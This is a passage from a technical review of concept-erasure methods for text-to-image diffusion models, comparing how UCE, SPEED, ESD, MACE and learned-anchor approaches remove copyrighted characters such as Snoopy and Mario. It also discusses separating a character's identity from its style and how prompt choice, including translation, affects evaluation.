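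This favours vectors far from the target. Lyu and colleagues intended this so that erasing "Mickey" would also erase "Mickey Mouse". But it gives little protection to closely related characters, and they list damage to Minnie Mouse among their failure cases.

The other protection works during generation. The program multiplies the correction by a strength $\gamma$, which is the larger of the cosine similarity between the whole prompt and the target's name and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. Cosine similarity alone is too weak a signal. A long prompt asking for a village under a swirling sky "in the style of Van Gogh" scores only 0.46 against "Van Gogh", but token overlap raises the strength to 1. A prompt that describes Snoopy without naming him doesn't get this increase, so the adapter applies a weaker correction.

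Both protections also weaken the erasure. In a test with Mickey on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a CLIP-based score for how well the pictures match the word "Mickey" fell from 72 to 46 without the protections, but only to 63 with them. Lyu and colleagues argue that Mickey is gone in both cases and that the lower score reflects changes to the background. Their sample pictures support this, though a few samples can't rule out that some Mickeys survived. The FID for Snoopy was 104 without the protections and 31 with them.

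An adapter can be moved between related models. Lyu and colleagues trained theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then attached them to version 1.5 and three popular community models without further training. Several adapters can also run at once, because their corrections add together.

### Solving for the edit directly

Closed-form editing computes new weights with linear algebra instead of training. A cross-attention layer uses one matrix to turn a token's vector into its key and another to turn it into its value. Let $W$ be either matrix. The edit replaces $W$ with a matrix that gives the same output for "Snoopy" as $W$ gave for "dog", so that the layer passes on the information for a dog when a user types "Snoopy".

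The best-known version is UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023). Place the target vectors side by side in a matrix $C_1$, their anchors in $C_*$ and the retain set in $C_0$. UCE finds the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert (W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_*\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert \Delta C_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The three terms measure how far the targets still are from their anchors, how far the retained concepts have moved, and how large the edit is overall. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

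$$\Delta = \alpha W\,(C_* - C_1)\,C_1^\top\left(\alpha C_1C_1^\top + \beta C_0C_0^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

*Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that the $\lambda$ term also guarantees that the inverse exists. Without the retain set, UCE reduces to an earlier method, TIME, which penalizes change equally in every direction.

A two-dimensional example makes the side effects visible. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that vectors pass through unchanged. The target is $(1, 0)$, the anchor is $(0, 1)$ and a neighbour sits at $(0.8, 0.6)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target. The edit has to move the target by $(-1, 1)$, and the smallest matrix that does so is

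$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix moves every vector in proportion to its overlap with the target. The neighbour moves 80% as far as the target and lands on $(0, 1.4)$, in exactly the same direction as the anchor. If the target is Snoopy and the neighbour is Mickey, both now point towards "dog". Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, because this edit sends every vector onto the anchor's line. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves far more room for them to point in different directions, but vectors that overlap more with the target still move further.

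UCE can reduce the damage if the neighbour is in the retain set. With the weights that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses for UCE ($\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$), the neighbour in the example moves only 47% as far as the target, but the target now moves only 53% of the way to the anchor. A smaller $\lambda$ improves both numbers but makes the edit larger. The figures wouldn't carry over to a real model, where the vectors are much longer and the same $\lambda$ has less effect.

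### Holding the neighbours still

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, replace this compromise with a strict condition: the retained vectors must not move at all, so $\Delta C_0 = 0$. To find the edits that satisfy it, they apply singular value decomposition to $C_0C_0^\top$, which sorts the directions of the vector space by how much the retained vectors use them. An edit that responds only to unused directions, the null space, cannot affect any retained vector. With these directions as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ projects onto the null space, and the problem becomes

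$$\min_\Delta\; \lVert (W+\Delta P)C_1 - WC_*\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

In the two-dimensional example, the neighbour uses one direction and leaves only the one at right angles to it. An edit confined to that direction can still carry the target all the way to the anchor:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.33 \\ 1 & -1.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit now leaves the neighbour unchanged, but it is 1.67 times as large as the smallest one. In general the factor is $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between target and neighbour. At a similarity of 0.98 it is about 5, because the edit can act only on the small part of the target that the neighbour doesn't share.

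A larger edit can do more harm to concepts outside the retain set. A second neighbour at $(0.8, -0.6)$ is just as close to the target but on the other side. The smallest edit moves it 80% as far as the target, while the null-space edit moves it 160% as far. Protecting Mickey might therefore make things worse for a less famous character that the editors forgot to include.

Protecting every character doesn't work either. Li, Wang and colleagues collected 1,352 fictional characters whose Wikipedia pages had at least 500,000 views over four years. That many vectors would normally span all 768 dimensions and leave no null space. SPEED therefore makes a trial edit without any protection, then protects only the characters that this edit shifts more than average. It adds slightly altered copies of these to cover the surrounding region, and holds the vectors for the start-of-text marker and the empty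 prompt fixed. It also treats very small singular values as zero, so the retained concepts stay only approximately in place.

The method changes only the value matrices, on the assumption that keys mostly control where a word acts in the picture and values mostly control what it contributes. A test with Van Gogh's style supports this. Editing the keys alone lowered the model's CLIP score for the style from 28.75 to 27.67, while editing the values alone lowered it to 26.29. Editing both lowered it only slightly further, to 26.24, and did more damage to other painters' styles.

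SPEED's gain over UCE was modest for a single character. After Li, Wang and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID for Mickey was 23 with SPEED and 25 with UCE. SPEED's score was not zero, which would mean perfect preservation, because its condition covers only the listed vectors and a full prompt about Mickey produces many others. The difference was much larger when they erased 100 celebrities at once. In pictures of the celebrities they meant to keep, a face detector could identify the person 86% of the time after SPEED and 21% after UCE, compared with 90% before any edit.

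*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE, another method for long lists of targets, which trains a separate LoRA for each target and then merges them by solving for a single set of weights in closed form. In the same celebrity test, MACE kept 80% of the other celebrities identifiable but took 29 minutes, compared with five seconds for SPEED. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions a related method for even more targets, EMCID, which makes more than 1,000 changes at once.

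### Swapping vectors while the picture forms

*Erase but Preserve*, by Li, Fu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and replaces the character's text vectors during generation. For each character, the method learns a new vector, "Anchor\*", instead of using an existing word as the anchor. This vector should give the same general shape as the character with different details.

A structure loss takes care of the shape. The program starts generating the target and stops early, while the picture is still a rough layout. From this point it estimates the finished picture twice, once with the target's name and once with the anchor, and blurs both estimates with a filter $f_L$ that keeps only coarse structure. The loss is the squared difference:

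$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_L(\hat{x}_0(c)) - f_L(\hat{x}_0(a))\rVert_2^2$$

The detail loss uses a clean reference picture of the character. The program adds just enough noise to hide the fine details and rewards the anchor for predicting that noise badly:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, a)\rVert_2^2$$

An anchor that helped the model restore Snoopy's ears and nose would score poorly here. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses and changes only the anchor's vector.

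The program acts only when a prompt contains a name from a prepared list, so a description alone does not trigger it. It replaces that name's vectors with the anchor's and mixes the anchor into the end-of-text marker and the padding, which also carry traces of the character. It first runs the original prompt unchanged and measures how much the coarse structure changes from one step to the next. The replacement begins once that change stops growing, which indicates that the layout has begun to settle. In the paper's example, this happened at about $t = 720$ on a scale that runs from 1,000 down to 0.

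Li, Fu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their set of 80 animation characters and 100 pictures of each. Their detector, LLaVA-1.5, found the target in 6.0% of the pictures, down from 66.9% with the unedited model. Entering the character's name as a negative prompt, which steers the model away from it, lowered the rate to 11.1%.

They then removed the parts of the method one at a time. Without the structure loss, the anchor learned nothing useful and the detector still found the character in 55.0% of pictures. Detection was 21.0% without the detail loss and 12.7% without the treatment of the marker and padding. Starting the replacement at the first step, instead of delaying it, lowered detection to 3.0% but changed the rest of the scene much more. Similarity to the unedited picture fell from 0.467 to 0.319 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means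 identical. The delay therefore preserves more of the user's composition but doubles the share of pictures in which the character survives.

The real name also controls the first part of the process, and the structure loss then keeps the anchor close to the same outline. This could leave Snoopy's silhouette and posture in place. If a character has a very distinctive outline, such as Mickey's three circles, a picture could pass the detector and still resemble the original closely enough to risk a copyright claim.

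### Choosing the anchor

The simplest anchor is the empty prompt. SPM uses it by default, and Li, Wang and colleagues used it for SPEED's character experiments, even though they explain the method with the example of replacing "Snoopy" with "dog". The user doesn't have to choose a replacement, but what then appears depends on the rest of the prompt and on the method. In the SPEED comparison, RECE, a more aggressive method related to UCE, turned Snoopy into a landscape with no subject and Mickey into a generic person.

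The other common choice is a broader category, which suits some characters better than others. Lyu and colleagues mapped Snoopy to "dog", Mickey to "mouse" and SpongeBob to "sponge" when they tested Concept Ablation. Kumari and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to the choice of anchor, because "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" both worked for Grumpy Cat. But all of these are cats, so the test hardly applies to a character with no obvious category.

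The formulas would also work with another protected character as the replacement. Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrate SPEED on the newer model SDXL by turning Superman into Batman, and Lyu and colleagues turn Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader. Both examples are meant to demonstrate flexible editing. They would be useless to the owner as erasure, although a test only for Superman would record a success.

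Li, Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the anchor matters. In four existing methods, they replaced the general anchors (the empty prompt or "toy") with the learned ones and changed nothing else. Detection in the table is the share of pictures in which LLaVA-1.5 identified the target.

| Method | Detection, general anchor | Detection, learned anchor | SSIM, general anchor | SSIM, learned anchor |
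|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 36.0% | 13.6% | 0.315 | 0.358 |
| UCE | 9.6% | 7.2% | 0.248 | 0.382 |
| Concept Ablation | 6.0% | 3.2% | 0.268 | 0.315 |
| MACE | 9.0% | 17.5% | 0.282 | 0.302 |

The learned anchor greatly improved ESD, which had been the weakest of the four methods, but with MACE, detection nearly doubled. Li, Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but MACE, which trains a separate LoRA for each character, may learn less when the target and anchor look so alike. All four methods kept more of the original scene with a learned anchor, as one would expect from a substitute that fills roughly the same space.

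The comparison would be more informative if it included anchors chosen by hand. "Toy" is a poor substitute for most characters, and the table doesn't show whether a learned vector would beat "dog" for Snoopy or "fish" for Nemo. The ESD result is also hard to reconcile with the test by Lyu and colleagues, where the same variant removed Snoopy more thoroughly than any other method. They tested three characters with short template prompts and a CLIP score, while Li, Fu and colleagues used 80 characters, prompts written by GPT-4o and a vision-language model as the detector. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

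### Carrying the methods over to newer models

Nearly all the numbers above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predicts noise and is conditioned on the prompt through cross-attention. Newer models often differ in both respects.

Predicting a velocity instead of noise turns out to be a small obstacle. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of the way that model generates pictures. But guidance works on velocities just as it does on noise, so the formula needs only a change of symbol:

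$$v_\theta(x_t, t, c) \leftarrow v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline that trains on an adapted ESD loss of this kind and also penalises the image's attention to the target's tokens. It also describes DVE, which needs no training and treats a concept as a direction in the velocity field. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) departs further from the older methods by treating erasure as a reward for the model to maximise. The incompatibility seems to have come more from the original code than from the idea.

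The change in attention is harder to handle. UCE works on any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Many recent transformers instead process text and picture tokens together in the same attention layers, so an editor has to decide which matrices correspond to the old cross-attention matrices. Li, Wang and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3 but show only sample pictures. MACE works only on diffusion models because its training relies on their denoising schedule, so it can't be used on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece.

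Replacing text vectors avoids this problem because the replacement happens before the image network processes them. Li, Fu and colleagues applied their method to five further models. Models with the same text encoder can share an anchor, so one learned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also works on 1.5. SDXL has two text encoders, so the method has to learn a vector for each. LLaVA-1.5 detected the target in 5.6% of the pictures from SDXL and in 7.9% of those from Z-Image, a transformer released in 2025 that predicts velocities. Z-Image also had the lowest SSIM of the models they tried, at 0.392, so the replacement changed its scenes the most.

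These rates are similar to the 6.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Li, Fu and colleagues give no baseline rates for the unedited SDXL and Z-Image. Baselines can differ a good deal between models. Lyu and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 often draws Snoopy and SpongeBob badly even when unedited.

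## Separating a character's identity from its style

Copyright covers Snoopy but generally not the style in which Charles Schulz drew him. An ideal edit would therefore remove Snoopy but keep the model's ability to draw in that style. Four prompts are enough to check this: Snoopy and an ordinary dog, each as a *Peanuts*-style line drawing and in an unrelated style, such as oil painting.

| Subject | As a *Peanuts*-style line drawing | As an oil painting |
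|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | Snoopy goes, the line stays | Snoopy goes, the oil paint stays |
| Ordinary dog | No change | No change |

This two-by-two test also gives working definitions of identity and style. Snoopy's identity is whatever lets viewers name him in both pictures of the top row, and his style is whatever the two line drawings have in common. In the top row, the edit must remove Snoopy and keep the requested style. If the edited model responds to "Snoopy in oils" with a photograph of a dog, a detector will count this as a success, although the edit has removed the oil style along with the character.

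The tester has to run all four prompts on the unedited model first, especially the one for an ordinary dog in the *Peanuts* style. Snoopy is the best-known dog in *Peanuts*, so the unedited model may well draw him anyway. If it does, the picture should change after erasure, and that change doesn't show that erasure damaged the style. A long-haired brown dog or a horse would give a clearer comparison.

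### Why an ordinary dog in the same line is at risk

A model associates the name "Snoopy" with whatever his pictures have in common. If nearly all of them are line drawings, that includes flat white shapes and black outlines. A character who appeared in many styles would be easier to separate from style, because the model would associate his name only with the features that stayed the same. Snoopy also exists as a plush toy, but the hero of a little-read webcomic may appear only in one artist's drawings, which would make him harder to separate from that artist's style.

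A small extension of the earlier matrix example shows the consequences. Describe each prompt by three numbers: how much Snoopy, how much *Peanuts* line and how much ordinary dog it contains. Since the line comes with the name, "Snoopy" is $t = (1, 1, 0)$. A plain dog is $(0, 0, 1)$ and a dog in the *Peanuts* line is $(0, 1, 1)$. The smallest edit that carries the target $t$ to an anchor $a$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{(a - t)\,t^\top}{t^\top t}$$

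With "dog" as the anchor, the plain dog stays where it is, but the line-drawn dog moves to $(-0.5, 0.5, 1.5)$ and loses half of its line. With the line-drawn dog as the anchor, the line-drawn dog moves to $(-0.5, 1, 1.5)$ and keeps the whole line, so it helps to choose an anchor in the target's own style. Snoopy in oils is $(1, 0, 0)$, leaving out a fourth number for the oil paint. Either edit removes only half of him, because he shares only half of what the edit responds to. Real text vectors don't have such separate axes, but the example shows how one edit can damage an unrelated line drawing and still leave Snoopy in the oil painting.

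### What viewers recognise a character by

Outline, colours, costume, face and props all contribute to a character's identity. Snoopy has a large round nose, black ears on a white head, a red collar and a red kennel. Plenty of dogs have white coats and black ears, and any dog can lie on a red kennel, so none of these features is enough alone, but together they leave little doubt that the dog is Snoopy. A prompt doesn't have to mention all of a character's features to produce its likeness. According to He and colleagues, most models, including DALL·E 3, draw Mario when asked for a generic video-game plumber.

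The evidence is mixed on how far an outline alone can identify a character. The learned anchors of Li, Fu and colleagues roughly keep a character's outline but change its details. With these anchors, BLIP-3, the second of their two detectors, found the character in only 4.0% of pictures, compared with 64.7% for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 80 characters they tested varied in shape, including 36 with human-like bodies and 23 in animal form.

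In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove a brand from a picture while keeping the product. They digitally painted out the badge in 99 generated pictures of BMWs. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, still identified the brand in every one, from features such as the paired "kidney" grille and body shape.

That 100% should be discounted somewhat, because the judge had to choose among twelve brands or "no brand", and only three of the twelve make cars. It also named a brand in about 21% of pictures that had none. The painted-out pictures kept the headlights and bodywork, much more than an outline. Still, removing the most obvious identifying mark clearly left plenty of other clues to the brand.

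Colour may be the most awkward cue, because it can belong to the character and to the drawing style at once.

### Mario without his name

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tried to make edits more selective by giving the target and the anchor the same context. Ordinary training maps "Mario" to a neutral substitute. Theirs maps "Mario fighting", for instance, to the substitute fighting:

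$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, k + c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, k + a) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $c$ is the target, $a$ is the anchor and $k$ is the shared context. Because $k$ appears on both sides, the loss mainly reflects the difference between Mario and his substitute. This resembles using a line-drawn dog as the anchor for Snoopy, except that most of the contexts are actions and settings rather than drawing styles.

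They added the idea to five existing methods. Four trained on 20 sets of prompts. The fifth, UCE, which solves for its weights directly, used five sets and mixed a trace of words such as "plumber" into the vectors for Mario. They tested the methods on 1,000 pictures at five levels of difficulty. The lowest level used prompts like "A photo of Mario". The next three levels added an action, then an object, then another character such as Princess Peach. The highest level left out Mario's name.

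A vision-language model compared each picture with a reference picture of Mario and scored the resemblance from 0 to 4. Pham and colleagues converted these scores to percentages. A score of 12.70 is therefore an average resemblance, not the percentage of pictures in which Mario appeared.

| Method | All prompts, original training | All prompts, shared contexts | Prompts without the name, original training | Prompts without the name, shared contexts |
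|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.25 | 13.50 | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| UCE | 21.78 | 26.58 | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| AP | 12.70 | 8.60 | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 11.03 | 6.00 | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.28 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 5.25 |

The shared contexts cut the resemblance score by about a third for AP and by nearly half for AGE, two newer methods that train the noise prediction towards an anchor. ESD improved less, while UCE and ACE got worse. Even for AP, nearly four-fifths of the remaining resemblance came from prompts without Mario's name. One of these describes a stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, moustache, overalls and white gloves, in a "cartoon with Nintendo style". This prompt combines identity cues with style, so a high score can't show which of them made Mario reappear.

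The scoring instructions have the same problem, because they mix some style into the identity score. Under them, the judge must treat the face as decisive but also consider outline, colour palette, and "linework and texture". A fully recognisable Mario in watercolour could therefore lose points for the brushwork, and a different plumber could gain points for having Nintendo's shading.

Pham and colleagues also report that colours and textures survived while Mario himself became unrecognisable, but they observed this in sample pictures and did not measure it. It is unclear whether this result is desirable. Bright, flat colour is part of the style, but a red cap over blue overalls is part of how people recognise Mario, and the scoring instructions count the palette towards resemblance. Testing a prompt for an ordinary baker in the same style would help to settle this. The checks for side effects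 instead used prompts for ten other characters, such as Batman and Sonic. With AP, the resemblance score for those characters rose only slightly, from 73.95 to 74.35.

The team had clearer numbers for brands, where the thing to preserve is a product or a scene. They used the test set by Malarz and colleagues, which measures the share of pictures that still show the brand and how closely each picture otherwise matches the original. Adding shared contexts to ESD cut the share of pictures showing Apple's brand from 16.3% to 8.5% and raised the similarity score from 70% to 79%. ESD removed McDonald's completely with or without shared contexts, but adding them raised similarity from 18% to 32%.

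In the original comparison by Malarz and colleagues, some edits removed the brand only by destroying the picture. ESD-u on SDXL left no brand and no measurable similarity to the original, but it still scored 50% overall because the score averages brand removal and similarity. The best method, UCE on SDXL, scored only 67%.

### Recognition as a matter of degree

Li, Fu and colleagues treat erasure as a dial. They mix the text vector for the character with the vector for its learned anchor:

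$$e' = e_{anchor} + \alpha\,(e_{target} - e_{anchor}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the anchor completely replaces the character's vector, and at $\alpha = 1$ the vector is unchanged. They varied $\alpha$ for four characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded how often the two detectors recognised each one.

Recognition of Winnie the Pooh and Stitch rose steeply within a narrow range of $\alpha$, while recognition of Minnie Mouse and Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, rose more gradually. A steeper rise didn't mean that a character became recognizable at a smaller $\alpha$. Of the four, Minnie needed the smallest $\alpha$ to reach high recognition and Stitch needed the largest.

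Li, Fu and colleagues think Minnie is recognisable so early because her features are so distinctive. The anchor may also contribute, since if it preserves the outline of her ears and bow, detectors can recognise her from very little else. Four characters are too few to choose between these explanations, or to say which kinds of character generally become recognisable early.

Using one value of $\alpha$ for all characters would therefore be a poor choice. At some values, detectors will readily recognise Minnie but not Stitch, even though the formula has removed the same fraction of both vectors. A steep curve also leaves little margin for error, since a slightly weaker edit could bring back most of the character.

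A gradual curve is ambiguous because the recognition rate is an average over many pictures. Every picture might look a little like Minnie, or some might show her perfectly and others not at all. A rights holder would have much more reason to object to the perfect likenesses. Publishing pictures from near the middle of the curve along with the rate would help readers distinguish the two cases.

The single control, $\alpha$, also scales the whole difference $e_{target} - e_{anchor}$, which contains everything the model associates with the name, including any style it learned with it. The layout of the scene hardly changed with $\alpha$, according to the structural similarity scores, but these scores are weak evidence of whether the linework changed. To remove Snoopy and keep Schulz's linework, an editor would need to reduce the part of the difference that represents the character without changing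 the part that represents the style.

### Crossing styles with objects

The closest published experiment to the two-by-two test uses ordinary objects. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected 20 photographs for each of 20 classes, such as dogs and horses, and used a commercial service to redraw each one in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results so that it could draw every object in every style, and trained separate classifiers to recognise the object and the style.

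In one evaluation, researchers erased a single object or style and then measured how often pictures from prompts for the target no longer showed it. They also measured how often classifiers still recognised the remaining concepts of the same kind and, separately, those of the other kind. If the target is "dog", the last measure covers styles, so it checks whether erasing a subject also affects drawing style.

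Erasing an object often damages style too. When ESD erased objects, it succeeded in 92% of pictures, but the styles remained recognisable in only 44%. SalUn, which maps the target to a randomly chosen other concept, succeeded in 87% and kept the styles in 99.6%. In the sample pictures, the model treated with ESD answered prompts for many different objects with vague shapes like waves or trees, whereas the one treated with SalUn drew a different, clearly outlined object in the requested style. Like the arithmetic with Snoopy, these pictures suggest that a definite replacement protects style better than pushing the model away from the target.

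Later methods have improved some of these numbers. *CE-SDWV* (2025) reports that after it erased one style, the classifiers still recognised the other styles 98.62% of the time, compared with 81% for ESD in the original study.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried to erase a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style.

| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated pictures kept |
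|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91% | 5% | 15% | 84% |
| UCE | 76% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Concept Ablation | 48% | 10% | 56% | 82% |
| SPM | 46% | 41% | 36% | 68% |
| SalUn | 42% | 62% | 71% | 87% |

The edits that most reliably removed the combination of object and style also badly damaged the model's ability to generate each one separately. Testing ESD only on the combination and on unrelated pictures would have given scores of 91% and 84%, without showing that the style had almost vanished from other objects. For a character, this would be like checking for Snoopy and for a landscape photograph but never for an ordinary dog drawn in the *Peanuts* style. The scores for the same object in other styles have to be read differently for characters, because dogs in other styles are meant to survive in this test, whereas Snoopy in oils is meant to disappear.

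Another reason UnlearnCanvas is less informative about characters is that every object in it appears in every style, so training on it does not tie dogs to one particular drawing style. This makes the measurements clean, but it removes the difficulty presented by a character learned in a single style. The set also contains classes and no individuals, so its object classifier could not distinguish Snoopy from any other dog.

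Its styles are also unusually easy to recognise. The style classifier correctly identified the style of about 98% of generated pictures. In a similar check based on real art, a classifier trained on the WikiArt collection was right for 56.7% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. A test on Schulz's drawing style would probably be closer to the second case.

### Removing the style and keeping the subject

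Some artists want the opposite edit, one that keeps the dog but removes their manner of painting. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, call this style purification, and their method, CAPE, uses three of the four cells of a two-by-two test. For a dog in Van Gogh's style, the program also takes the model's internal features for another subject in the same style and for the dog in a different style. It then looks for directions $u$ that maximise

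$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^\top\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u}$$

Here $A$ stands for the original request, $P$ for a new subject in the same style, and $N$ for the same subject in a new style. Each $\Sigma$ measures how the features of two pictures vary together. The numerator is large for directions that persist when the subject changes, and the denominator lowers the ratio for directions that persist when the style changes. CAPE selects the 15 directions with the highest ratios and, during generation, weakens them in the keys and values of the self-attention layers, through which different parts of the picture influence one another.

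Exchanging $P$ and $N$ would turn this into a search for identity. It would look for directions that are present in both a line drawing and an oil painting of Snoopy but weak in an ordinary dog drawn in the same line style. Zhang, Zhang and Liu use the exchange only as a control in their work on artists. For characters, it would work only if the model can paint Snoopy in oils, because the comparison can't separate his identity from the style if both prompts produce the same line drawing.

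Tests of CAPE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used seven artists, three prompts for each and five random seeds. A CLIP-based check still detected 97.5% of the objects named in the prompts, slightly more than with any competing method. This check only covered whether a named object was still present, so a portrait could pass after losing the sitter's likeness. CAPE also changed texture the most, but ESD-x and MACE each scored better on a broader measure of style, so it is hard to say that CAPE removed the most style overall.

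The same study gives a reason to expect identity and style to behave differently. The team tested more than 70 concepts in each of three groups: artists' styles, objects and celebrities. For each concept, they transplanted an erased model's 16 cross-attention layers into the original model, one at a time. The most influential layer accounted for 21% of the total effect for styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. If characters are like celebrities, changing very few layers might be enough to remove them. But the team did not test cartoon characters, and they measured celebrities with a face recogniser and the other two groups with CLIP, which could explain part of the gap.

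Styles also differ in how many of a model's blocks they need. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) finds that in PixArt-α, which uses a newer transformer design, Picasso's style typically needs six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. A result for one artist's style may therefore not hold for another's, let alone for the house style of a cartoon.

### Testing characters in more than one style

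None of these studies erases a named character and then checks all four cells. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) comes close in its choice of targets, with ten characters, including Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Sonic, and five artists, including Van Gogh and Picasso. But it tests characters and artists separately, checking other characters after removing Mickey and other artists after removing Van Gogh. Neither test would cover Mickey in Van Gogh's style or an ordinary mouse in Mickey's style. Support for the claim that an edit can remove a character and keep its style therefore comes mainly from tests on ordinary objects and from sample pictures.

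Invented characters would allow a better experiment. Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, generated 20 fictional characters and logos and showed them in varied scenes and forms, such as an action figure or a print on a T-shirt. They used the pictures to test whether models that answer questions about images can forget a character, so their results do not carry over to image generators, but the pictures could be reused. A researcher could teach a generator one invented character in a single style and another in twenty styles, erase both, and measure whether pictures of ordinary subjects in the first character's style degrade more. Researchers cannot do this with Snoopy, because nobody outside the training process controlled how many of his pictures were line drawings.

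## Choosing the prompts: names, descriptions and other languages

A removal score depends on the prompts as well as on the edit, so the same method can look thorough in one study and weak in another.

The first erasure papers used few prompts per concept. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted them, leaving out nudity and similar targets, for which researchers share a large common set of prompts. The ESD and UCE papers used one each, the MACE paper five, the Concept Ablation paper ten and the Selective Amnesia paper 50. A tester can generate many different pictures from one prompt, because each starts from new noise, but more pictures of "a photo of Snoopy" don't show how the model responds to other wordings. Testing only a few pictures also leaves the result uncertain. If Snoopy appears in none of ten pictures, his true rate of appearance could still be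 as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Ten thousand prompts for one name

Moon and colleagues built a much larger test, HUB, with 33 targets. They class ten of these as intellectual property: Buzz Lightyear, Homer Simpson, Luigi, Mario, Mickey Mouse, Pikachu, Snoopy, Sonic, SpongeBob and Stitch. They had a language model, Llama 3.1, list 15 aspects of a picture of each character, such as setting, clothing and posture. The model then wrote short scenes around random combinations of up to three aspects. One prompt describes Pikachu in a medieval knight's armour, and another describes him sheltering from the rain under a small umbrella.

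This gave about 10,000 prompts per target. Fifteen aspects allow 575 combinations, so if the program used them all, each produced about 17 prompts, and many of these are probably variations on the same scene. The prompts cover many situations, but they name the character, so they don't test whether a description without the name still produces it.

The team erased one character at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a vision-language model as the detector. They also had a language model translate 1,000 of the prompts for each target into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The table gives the average target proportion for the ten characters alongside the unedited model's rate. Receler trains a small adapter with ESD's objective and adds a mask meant to confine the change to the target.

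| Model | English prompts | Share of unedited rate | Translated prompts | Share of unedited rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.3% | 100% | 51.0% | 100% |
| Concept Ablation | 33.0% | 48% | 25.3% | 50% |
| Selective Amnesia | 16.3% | 24% | 9.0% | 18% |
| ESD | 4.7% | 7% | 1.6% | 3% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 5% | 1.4% | 3% |
| Receler | 2.6% | 4% | 0.8% | 2% |

MACE left the character in 5.0% of the pictures generated from English prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from the target's name at inference time, left it in 34.9%.

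Some of these results contradict the comparison by Li, Fu and colleagues in an earlier section. With general anchors, their detector found the character in 36.0% of pictures after ESD and 6.0% after Concept Ablation, almost the reverse of HUB's figures. Both teams used language models to write varied prompts, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The anchor may explain part of it, because in HUB, Concept Ablation replaced each character with "animated character". Mickey is an animated character, so a model could meet that target and still draw him.

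Adding details to a name can also weaken an edit, at least for ordinary objects. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, combined 79 objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials in prompts like "an image of a small red wooden car". Their verifiers found the object in about 92% of pictures from the unedited models. After erasure by six methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, they still found it in 23% to 35%. HUB's scenes had much less effect on characters erased with those three named methods. "Snoopy" may be easier to suppress than "car" because it has only one meaning, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

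Saha and colleagues also erased broad categories and then prompted the model for their members. After they erased "vehicle", for instance, they tested "car" and "red car". In six categories, the members still appeared more than 80% of the time. Someone who erased "Pokémon" would also have to test "Pikachu".

### What translation changes

Concept Ablation was no more effective on the translated prompts than on the originals. In both cases, the character appeared about half as often as it did with the unedited model. The character appeared in fewer pictures from the translated prompts (25.3% instead of 33.0%) because the unedited model also drew the characters less often from them. With ESD, UCE and Receler, the rate was even lower relative to the unedited model, which suggests that users couldn't get round these edits simply by switching to one of the five languages.

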